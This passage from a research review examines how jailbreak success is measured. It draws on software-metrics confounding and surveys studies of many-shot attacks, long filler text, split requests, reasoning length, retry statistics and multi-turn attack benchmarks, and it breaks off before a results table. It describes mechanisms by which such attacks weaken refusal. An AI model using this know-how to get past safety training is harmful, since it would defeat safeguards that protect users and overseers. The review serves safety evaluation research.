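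Tahir and colleagues analysed 23 Java systems with about 2.5 million lines of code. They split each metric's association with faults into an indirect part that runs through size and a direct part that remains when size is fixed, and repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty. Coupling between objects was the only metric for which size acted as a mediator in most systems (13 of the 23). Because the other metrics gave mixed results, they advised against adjusting for size by default and recommended testing each system, then considering an adjustment only where the tests find a significant effect of size.

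Tahir and colleagues' scoring rule makes size look less important than it was, because it counted mediation only when the direct part of the association was also significant. In Mylyn, a tool for programmers, the total association between the coupling metric "response for a class" and the number of faults was 0.00168, and the indirect part, through size, was 0.00171. The direct part was practically zero, so size accounted for the whole association. Tahir and colleagues define this as complete mediation, but their rule scored it as no mediation. The 13 systems are therefore those in which coupling kept some association of its own, and the low counts for other metrics probably leave out cases in which size explained everything.

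The advice to adjust after finding mediation is also questionable, because adjusting for a true mediator removes part of coupling's effect. Tahir and colleagues use "mediation" for what El Emam and colleagues called confounding, and Tahir's tests cannot distinguish the two. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, explains that any mediation analysis must start from an assumed causal model.

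### Dividing by size

Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by dividing each metric by size. In *Revisiting the Debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this on about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects. One of their metrics was McCabe complexity, which is 1 plus the number of decision points in a method. After they divided it by lines of code, it was still correlated with size, but negatively, probably because short methods then look complex simply for being short. A two-line method with no decision points scores 1/2, while a twenty-line method with three scores 4/20. Other metrics remained positively correlated with size after division.

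The type-token ratio has the same weakness as a measure of attack complexity, because dividing by the number of words does not remove the influence of length.

Chowdhury and colleagues had more success with regression. When they put size and another metric into the same model, the other metric still helped predict how much a method would change in later versions. This counts against the claim that size is the only useful metric, but the models predicted change rather than faults, and better prediction does not establish a cause.

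They also found that the usefulness of some metrics depends on size. For example, the depth of nested blocks predicts changes better in short methods than in long ones, because it varies less among long methods. Attack complexity might likewise matter in short prompts but hardly at all in long ones, and a single coefficient averaged over all lengths would hide the difference.

### What a record of faults leaves out

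Adjusting for size does not help if the record of faults is misleading. El Emam and colleagues cite 2000 work by Fenton and Ohlsson in which faults found before release were a poor guide to faults found afterwards. The suggested reason was that the number found before release depends on testing effort. For example, two modules might each have ten faults. Testers spend a month on the first and find eight, then spend a day on the second and find two. The first looks four times as faulty before release, but it has only two faults left for users to run into, while the second has eight.

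El Emam and colleagues counted only faults that had caused failures in actual use, which avoids differences in testing before release. But use is also uneven, and a class that runs constantly has more chances to fail than one that rarely runs.

Incomplete records are another problem. El Emam and colleagues identified faulty classes from the reasons developers recorded for each code change. If a developer fixed a fault without recording it, the class could be counted as not faulty. Bird and colleagues (2009) found in several projects that developers label only a fraction of their bug fixes, and that the labelled fixes are a biased sample. If developers label fixes more carefully in large, important classes, size will appear more strongly linked with faults than it is.

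In 2014, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall combined the results of many defect prediction studies and found that the research group mattered more to the results than the prediction algorithm it was testing. Critics replied that research groups tend to work with particular datasets, so part of the apparent group effect could come from the data. In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (2018), Shepperd, Hall and Bowes objected that the critics' reanalysis covered only 21% of the data.

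The critics' point is another case of confounding. Comparing algorithms across papers by different groups can still be misleading, whether the cause is the group's habits or its choice of data. Ahmad, Chowdhury and Holmes (2024) list five choices analysts have to make when relating metrics to maintenance, including how to measure size, how to adjust for it and how to combine results from different projects. Jailbreak researchers face similar choices when they pick the models, the harmful requests and the judge.

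### Counterparts in jailbreak attacks

Most of the variables in this dispute have a close counterpart in research on attacks:

| Software | Jailbreak attacks |
|---|---|
| A class | An attack prompt or conversation |
| Coupling, methods per class, response for a class | Attack complexity |
| Lines of code | Attack length |
| A fault found in a class | An answer that the judge counts as harmful |
| Testing effort | Attempts and computing power spent on an attack |
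| Programmer skill | Attacker skill |
| Bug fixes that developers record | Attacks that people publish or datasets include |
| Research group | The team that chooses the models, requests and judge |

The analogy fails in one important respect, because attackers adapt to the model, while a class does not grow longer when a test fails to find a fault in it. An attacker who gets a refusal may well add text and try again, so the length of an attack can be a result of earlier failures as well as a possible cause of success.

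Lengthening prompts after failed attempts can create an association between length and success even where length has no effect. Suppose attackers make 100 harmful requests, of which 50 succeed half the time and 50 succeed 10% of the time, regardless of wording. On the first try, with short prompts, 30 succeed. The attackers lengthen the other 70 prompts and try again. On average, 45 of those 70 are from the harder group, and about 17 succeed, or 24%. Longer prompts would therefore succeed less often than short ones, and adjusting for complexity would not correct this, because the cause is the difficulty of the remaining requests.

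## The length of an attack

Researchers can avoid the bias that retries create by setting the length of a prompt themselves. Since 2024, several teams have added text to harmful requests and measured the effect on refusal. Longer prompts weakened refusal in many of these experiments, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the model and on what the added text contained.

### Why observed conversations are not enough

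In the red-teaming conversations that Burden and colleagues analysed, length and complexity correlated at 0.949. As with class size and methods per class in software, so close a correlation leaves little information about their separate effects. The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.949²) ≈ 10.

Here r is the correlation between the two predictors. A factor of 10 means that the variance of each estimated effect is ten times what it would be if length and complexity were uncorrelated. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about three times as large. An effect of 0.3 would stand out clearly with a standard error of 0.1, but could easily be chance with a standard error of 0.32.

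More data would help estimate a separate effect of complexity. For that purpose, though, 5,000 such conversations provide about as much information as 500 with uncorrelated predictors, and the RLHF model's 158 harmful conversations provide about as much as 16. Even a huge sample would leave a problem, because conversations that are long but simple, or short but complex, tend to be unusual in other ways. They may contain pasted code or repeat the same demand, and either could affect whether the model refuses.

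### Learning from hundreds of examples

The best-known attack that relies on length is many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0 and other models of that period. On Claude 2.0, it never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On requests for malicious uses, the share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

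The results followed a power law. For n examples,

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K.

The left side gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes more probable. C sets how hard the attack is at the start, α sets how quickly extra examples help, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, so they suggested that the attack works through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights.

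Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged, even when the training included many-shot attacks. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Fitting in that many examples is hard in a short context window but much easier in a window of a million tokens.

More examples also mean more text, so the power law alone fits either explanation. Two other results favour learning over length. Examples only about discrimination failed to get the model to answer requests about deception, while examples from a broad mix of topics other than deception worked about as well as examples about deception. Adding a written warning before and after a 205-example prompt also cut success on deception requests from 61% to 2%, even though it made the prompt longer.

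### Replacing the examples with other text

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attack needs harmful examples. Each prompt had an instruction, up to 128,000 tokens of filler, and one of 50 requests that models refused without the filler. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They ran each experiment five times, randomly shuffling the examples each time.

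They varied the filler in several ways:

- **Number of examples.** Three collections filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, so the average example was about 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens long. Success depended mainly on total length. The number of examples affected only where success began to decline.
- **Topic.** Six single-topic collections gave similar results, and a mixture of topics had no consistent advantage.
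- **Harmfulness.** Harmless questions and answers did about as well as harmful ones. On the Llama models they did better at every length.
- **Repetition.** On the Llama models, one example repeated throughout the prompt beat a varied set of harmful examples, whether the repeated example was harmful or safe.
- **Format.** Ordinary prose beat questions and answers on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Meaningless Latin-like placeholder text matched or beat harmful examples on the Llama models.

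Kim and colleagues concluded that context length is the main factor in these attacks. With the two malicious instructions they tried, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. When the filler was prose, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens instead. A linear regression on such data could show a positive effect, a negative effect or none, depending on which lengths the prompts covered.

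The effect of length also depended heavily on the instruction. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length. All the later comparisons of filler used one of the malicious instructions, so they show that placeholder text can help a prompt that already pushes towards compliance, not that it defeats safety training on its own.

The null results for topic and harmfulness are also less precise than five repetitions might suggest, because each repetition reorders the examples but reuses the same 50 requests. If half of the requests succeed, the standard error from the choice of requests is about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could miss modest differences between kinds of filler.

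The conflict with Anil and colleagues over topic diversity may come from the choice of examples. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no harmlessness training. Developers may have trained newer models to resist familiar harmful examples in particular. A test on Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made the model more likely to comply and safe ones did not. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to safe ones. Safety training may have blocked this model from learning to comply from harmful examples in the prompt, while leaving it vulnerable to other kinds of long prompts.

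### Longer prompts in newer experiments

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded 80 plainly stated malicious requests with harmless text on a related subject. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%, even though the model refused less often, apparently because longer prompts made it worse at carrying out the requests.

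Two of Shah and colleagues' results are evidence against their claim that context length itself is a primary driver of the failures. Random web-page code of the same length had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B than related text did. With the length fixed at 20,000 tokens, attacks succeeded more often when the filler came between the request and the model's answer than when the request came last. One explanation they offer is that safety training mostly contains refusals that directly follow a request, so a long gap between request and answer is unfamiliar to the model. That would be a case of mismatched generalization.

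Their finding on random text seems to contradict the success of placeholder text in Kim's experiments. A malicious instruction could explain the difference. If it already pushes the model to comply, the placeholder text may only need to weaken refusal a little.

Length affects refusals less consistently in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. As the padding grew, GPT-5 kept refusing harmful tasks at a high rate, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the starting rate according to its main text.

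Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect better safety, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. The model's score on harmless tasks also halved over the same range.

The largest comparison of newer models found only a small effect on plainly stated requests. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid 100 harmful requests in text from old books and asked 15 models to act on what they found. In one condition the request appeared word for word. In three others it was split into fragments, and the model had to work out the goal. The figures are the average share of answers that did not fulfil the harmful request:

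| Added book text | Request stated outright | Request split into fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

For requests stated outright, more than half of the average drop came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Nine of the 15 models stayed at 98% or above with 64,000 tokens of added text. But some safe results may only mean that the model missed the request. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b handled 95% of them correctly with no added text and 75% with 64,000 tokens.

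Splitting the request reduced safety far more than lengthening the prompt did. With no book text, splitting lowered the rate of safe responses by 45 percentage points. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 13, with nearly all of that drop in the first 16,000 tokens. Models differed widely. On split requests, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% safe to 40% as the text grew, while Qwen3-next-80b-thinking rose from 44% to 60%.

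### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, so a lot of text can precede the final answer even when the attacker's prompt is short. If length itself weakened refusal, more reasoning should make these models easier to jailbreak.

By contrast, OpenAI's early results suggested that more reasoning can help a model resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. More reasoning generally made many-shot attacks less successful when they tried to induce a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Results on harmful requests were mixed. An attacking program could often find a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy, and extra reasoning did little to prevent this.

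Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning had almost no effect on how open-weight models responded to harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every reasoning budget they set, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Robustness declined, by 20% to 40%, only when they judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer. Longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful, as do the red-teaming conversations with more turns.

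In Fu's experiments, more reasoning made safe answers much more common. With split requests and 64,000 tokens of book text, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that long reasoning can do harm. In a pilot with 100 harmful requests, the model s1-32B complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its usual reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the length, so length alone may not explain the final increase.

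The full attack made models work through long, harmless puzzles, and it succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to four commercial models. An attacking model also revised the prompts in response to earlier answers, so these rates reflect the revisions as well as the length of the reasoning. A separate test of 50 requests on GPT-5-mini found no clear trend with reasoning effort: the attack succeeded on 36 requests at minimal effort, 38 at low and 34 at high.

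### The refusal signal as reasoning grows

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B. They first found a refusal direction and checked that it affects behaviour: removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. They then measured how strongly the model's activations pointed in that direction:

R = ⟨h, v⟩,

where h is the activation at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. All the requests came with the same puzzle, and the researchers cut off the model's puzzle reasoning at six lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, R fell as the reasoning grew, most strongly in the later layers. For harmless requests it hardly changed. Over a shorter range, up to 4,000 tokens, the model also paid less attention to the harmful request relative to the puzzle.

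A falling signal is easy to misread, because the measurement can depend on the words at the position where researchers take it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a 2026 study of a different attack, the onset projection onto a related "harm" direction was 2.80 without an attack, 0.22 when the answer began with an agreeable phrase, and −0.82 when it began with an innocuous phrase about a fun fact. The stable result for harmless requests in Qwen3-14B makes such a misreading less likely, since the puzzle text was similar for harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't rule it out, because a signal that starts low has less room to fall.

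Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from the model's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no drop. Gradual dilution of refusal would not produce such a sudden drop.

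The two results may differ because the models in Yin's experiments reasoned about the request, including its harmful content, while those in Zhao's reasoned about an unrelated puzzle. This would also fit the flat results from Wu and the gains in Fu's experiments, where more reasoning gave the model more opportunity to consider the request.

Reasoning about a request can support refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a small DeepSeek reasoning model to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's written reasoning and 70% when they removed it.

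### Why added text might weaken refusal

In-context learning explains why many harmful examples can work and why their variety sometimes matters. It might also explain why harmless questions and answers work, if they teach the model a general habit of answering. It does not explain well why prose and placeholder text work, because they contain no answers to imitate.

Diluted attention could explain a wider range of results. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it has read. If a passage has a score s* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the passage's share is

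a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose a harmful request has a weight e^(s*) of 100. Adding a thousand irrelevant tokens with a weight of 0.01 each would reduce the request's share of the total weight only to 91%, while adding four related passages with a weight of 100 each would reduce it to 20%. Related text should therefore weaken refusal more than random text, as Shah and colleagues found. Very large amounts of irrelevant text could still matter.

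*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea on a task with no harmful requests, in which small models had to find a number in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly. When the filler was replaced with statements in the same format as the answer, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, mostly because some of these statements gave conflicting values. Across five models and shorter texts, attention to the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. Liu did not intervene on attention, so these figures show only how well it predicts performance.

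Guard models, which flag unsafe text, show a similar pattern. *LongGuard* (2026) found that they caught 76% of unsafe samples in very short inputs but 25% after harmless filler extended the input to 32,000 tokens. Detection fell by only about 18 points when copies of the unsafe passage filled the space instead. Repetition also gives a guard model more chances to detect the passage, so the comparison may overstate the effect of dilution by filler.

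Dilution helps an attacker only if it weakens refusal more than comprehension, since a model that loses track of a request cannot fulfil it. Shah and colleagues saw this limit in Qwen 2.5 7B, which refused least often when the request was in the middle of the text but also gave the fewest harmful answers there.

A general loss of performance in long contexts would hurt both comprehension and refusal. It could plausibly explain the decline at middle lengths in Kim's experiments and the collapse of Grok 4 Fast. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of at least 7.9% when the model could not attend to any of 30,000 filler tokens. Liu objects that hiding tokens leaves an unnatural gap between positions. In the number-finding task, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46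 points at 32,000 tokens, but the same filler did not lower accuracy when the model could attend to it.

A general loss of ability in long contexts cannot explain all the failures of refusal. In Fu's experiments, GPT-oss-20b could still piece together 95% to 100% of harmless goals from fragments at 64,000 tokens, but its rate of safe answers to harmful goals fell to between 40% and 53%. The loss of ability also seems to vary with the strength of the model. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), removing irrelevant text raised Claude Haiku's score on a long-context test from 0.196 to 0.279, while larger models already had top scores without it.

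Length can therefore contribute to a jailbreak's success, and techniques that add text can work partly by making the prompt longer. Token count is still a crude measure of that contribution, because models respond very differently to 10,000 tokens of harmful examples, related prose or random code.

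## Attacker effort, from retries to skill

Long prompts and conversations usually take more effort than short ones. Effort can raise an attack's success rate even if nothing about the text weakens refusal, because a persistent attacker gets more chances. It is therefore hard to learn much from comparing an elaborate attack with a simple one unless both attackers had similar resources.

Researchers measure effort in several ways:

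- Attempts are separate tries at the same harmful request, each with a new prompt or a new answer from the model.
- Turns are the messages that an attacker sends within one conversation.
- Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations that the models involved in an attack carry out.
- Expert time is the hours that people spend finding and refining an attack.
- Skill is how much an attacker, human or model, achieves with a given amount of everything else.

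### How retries add up

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an elaborate attack works 5% of the time and a simple one works 10% of the time, 20 attempts give the elaborate attack a 64% chance of succeeding at least once and the simple one an 88% chance. But if the elaborate attack is tried 20 times and the simple one only once, a table that lists only the success rates, 64% and 10%, would make the elaborate attack look six times as effective, although it is half as effective per attempt.

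Real attempts may not be independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, resending the prompt achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, 100 attempts per request will produce at least one false success for 87% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

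### Requests that hold out

Retries help less when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every request had exactly that chance, 100 attempts would succeed on 63% of requests. Now let the chances vary between requests according to a distribution called Beta(1, 99). Its mean is also 1%, but nearly two thirds of requests fall below that and about 5% have a chance above 3%. The density is 99(1 − p)^98, so the average probability that N attempts all fail is

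∫₀¹ 99(1 − p)^98 (1 − p)^N dp = 99 / (99 + N).

For 100 attempts this is 99/199, so the attack succeeds on about 50% of requests, instead of the 63% that equal chances would give. For 1,000 attempts it succeeds on 91%, instead of more than 99.99%. The attack succeeds early on the easy requests, so most later attempts go to the hard ones.

The attack also seems to become less effective with repeated attempts. Among requests that have failed 100 times, the average chance of success per attempt is 0.5%, half the original figure, though no single request has become harder.

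In practice, some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several collections of scripted multi-turn attacks up to ten times each. By one judge's count, 7.0% of the prompts in an older collection succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in one try, and 33.6% succeeded within ten. If every prompt had the same 7.0% chance on each try, 52% would have succeeded within ten.

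### The dispute over a power law

In 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reported that success under repeated sampling followed a power law in the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, showed how variation between requests would produce one. If the chances follow a distribution Beta(α, β), the share of requests that survive a large number of attempts is approximately

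C·N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share to a tenth. If α is 0.5, they cut it only to about a third.

Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 100 attempts per request, estimated the distribution and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, partly because this method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

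Their results also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization worked less often on the first attempt than strings written by a specially trained attacker model. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the strings. Over many attempts, a simple attack can do better than a sophisticated one if it is less likely to keep failing on the same requests.

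Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law only for weaker attacks. When they added optimised strings to the prompts, the surviving share on some models fell faster, roughly as

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

The exponential factor appears when each attempt has at least some minimum chance of success, even for the requests the model resists most. A stronger commercial model still followed a power law under attack. Halder and colleagues therefore attribute the change to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

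Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. He tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. In one such test, with up to 10,000 noisy versions of each request, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli explains this rise by proposing that the chances of success across requests follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution has fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution.

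Biroli fitted his model on up to 100 attempts and predicted the share of requests for which every attempt would still have failed after up to 10,000. On two language models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng's method. His predictions were also more accurate with a stricter judge, which matters because a human audit found that only 14% of the answers flagged by his main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one.

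He also suggests that exponential decay comes from using too few requests. Once every request but the hardest has been jailbroken, the rest of the curve depends only on that request, and its chance of still being refused after N attempts, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially. When Biroli used smaller random subsets of his requests, the exponential decay began sooner, as this explanation predicts. But he did not test optimised strings like those in Halder's experiments, so the exponential decay there could still be a real effect of stronger attacks.

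The dispute has little practical effect when attackers make few attempts. On one of Biroli's models, his method and Feng's were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, beyond which fewer than one request in a thousand had failed every time. The dispute matters more for automated attackers who can make many thousands of attempts. If the exponent keeps rising, a power law fitted to a small test will overstate how many requests still fail after that many attempts.

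### When the attacker stops

The rule for ending an attack can make longer conversations look either more or less successful than shorter ones. Suppose every turn has a 20% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the attacker stops at the first success or after five turns. Every conversation that ends before the fifth turn is then a success, but only 20% of five-turn conversations are. Long conversations look much less successful, even though the fifth turn is as likely to succeed as the first.

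Suppose an attack needs three steps, the model complies with each step 70% of the time, and the attacker gives up at the first refusal. Conversations of one or two turns all fail, while 70% of three-turn conversations succeed. Long conversations look much more successful because a conversation reaches the third turn only if the model complied with the first two steps.

A better measure is the chance of success at a given turn among the conversations that reach it. In the five-turn example, this is 20% at every turn. It can still mislead when requests differ in difficulty, because the conversations that reach later turns tend to involve harder requests. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning the number of turns at random and following each conversation to its planned end.

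Automated attacks often stop at the first success. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Risk Under Pressure*, a study of computing power, so every failed attack used its full budget. For each number of steps an attacker was allowed, they calculated the share of all requests that had succeeded by then. They plotted this share against the average computing used per request, counting each attack's computing only until it succeeded. They did not compare short attacks with long ones, which would have made attacks with more steps look worse because every failure used the full budget.

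### Five multi-turn methods on equal terms

Published multi-turn attacks differ in their budgets, judges and stopping rules as well as in how they write prompts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo, Chain of Attack (CoA), Foot-In-The-Door (FITD), ActorBreaker and XTeaming under the same conditions. Each method tried to obtain 159 harmful behaviours from four models, and its success rate is the share it obtained.

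Each method first ran with roughly its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. It then ran with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. The results for GPT-5 are:

| Method | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
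|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place under the original conditions to second under the strictest ones, while FITD fell from second place to last. On GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, Crescendo ranked first under the strictest conditions and XTeaming ranked second.

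The smaller budget did the most harm to methods that rely on starting again. CoA can backtrack repeatedly, ActorBreaker can switch to a different line of approach, and XTeaming can restart with a new strategy. All three lost at least 20 percentage points on GPT-5. Crescendo hardly changed, and on GPT-4o its success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A tighter budget is unlikely to have helped it, so differences of about five points could easily be chance. Crescendo's lead of 4 to 8 points over XTeaming on the other three models is therefore at best weak evidence that it works better on any one of them.

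The choice of judge made an even larger difference for some methods. On GPT-4o, FITD's success rate fell from 86.8% by its own judge to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Permissive judging may also have weakened the attacks, because a method that stops once its own judge counts a success makes no further attempts that might satisfy the other two. The three-judge figures may therefore understate what FITD could achieve with a stricter judge guiding it.

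Zhang and colleagues then tested which parts of an attack matter once budgets and judges are equal. They started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another method. The component that writes the prompts accounted for most of the remaining variation. Replacing it lowered success substantially, while changing how the attack revises failed prompts or decides when to retry had moderate effects.

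The two strongest methods, Crescendo and XTeaming, adapt each new message to the model's previous replies, while the other three use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this adaptation may explain the difference in strength, though the prompt writers also differ in other ways.

A more elaborate strategy did not give a clear advantage. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy, while XTeaming generates a pool of different ones. With the other components unchanged, Crescendo's prompt writer reached a high success rate within a few runs, and XTeaming's caught up as it tried more strategies. Random variation within one strategy eventually gave about as much coverage as deliberately varying the strategy.

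Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the results for separate parts could predict how well a new combination would work. They combined the strongest parts of two methods, and the new attack had a higher success rate than either original on 19 of 21 models. This is good evidence that the parts have effects of their own, but it does not show exactly how much each contributes, because the researchers changed the parts in a fixed order from one starting attack, and a part's effect may depend on the other parts present. For commercial models, the success rates may reflect filters as well as safety training.

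### Extra turns or extra chances

Multi-turn attacks got much of their reputation from a comparison that changed more than the number of turns. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-prompt attacks. Besides having more turns, the human attackers could use their judgement and learn from refusals.

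*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Are Thought to Be* (2025) argues that using multiple turns adds little to an attack's success. After accounting for what attackers learn from refusals, it found that automated multi-turn attacks were about as effective as repeatedly sampling single-turn ones. The results in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) are consistent with this. Given the same number of queries, the multi-turn attack Crescendo did worse than two methods that repeatedly rewrite a single prompt.

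*M2S* (2025) found that multi-turn jailbreaks written by people could keep or even increase their success when combined into one prompt. The model then reads much the same material without having complied with earlier requests, which counts against the idea that gradual commitment is necessary. The single prompts still depended on human effort, because people had to develop the conversations first.

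*MultiBreak* provides the main evidence on the other side. Song and colleagues compared conversations of two to six turns with single prompts for the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. The attacker wrote every message in advance, so adaptation to the target's replies cannot explain the gap.

But selection could explain much of that advantage. Song and colleagues generated conversations, tested them on several models and kept those that succeeded, sometimes after a rewrite. The single prompts came from a different attacker model and did not go through the same process, so the conversations had in effect benefited from extra attempts before the test began. The widening gap has a similar problem, because the researchers grouped conversations by the number of turns that a successful jailbreak had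 needed.

For goals in the five categories where single prompts did worst, success rose by as much as 44.8% with six-turn conversations. These gains, the largest, warrant particular caution because categories chosen for their low scores include some that scored low by chance, and those would tend to score higher in any new test.

The two sides also count attempts differently. Suppose a six-turn conversation succeeds 30% of the time and a single prompt 8% of the time. The conversation is far better per attempt, but if the attacker sent six single prompts instead, at least one would succeed 39% of the time, assuming the tries were independent. A fair test would use the same prompt writer for both kinds of attack, with the same number of messages and the same chance to learn from refusals.

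On present evidence, conversations can work better than single prompts even when each gets only one attempt, but much of their advantage probably comes from extra chances and from using the model's replies. An attacker can get both without a long conversation by reading a refusal, starting again and writing a better single prompt.

### Success for a given amount of computing

Attacks that send the same number of messages can still require very different amounts of computation. *Fair ASR* (2026) gave 11 single-prompt attacks the same number of calls to the target model and found that simple techniques were competitive and that the ranking changed with the number of calls allowed. Some attacks made fewer calls to the target by making more calls to a separate attacker model, so counting only target calls may make an attack look more efficient than it is.

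Ehghaghi and colleagues put both kinds of call on one scale by estimating the number of arithmetic operations. Reading or writing L tokens with a model of P parameters takes about 2PL operations. Their study covered three attacks: wrapping the request in a randomly chosen template, having an attacker model rewrite it after each failure, and using the target's internal gradients to search for a string that weakens refusal. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request, the results were:

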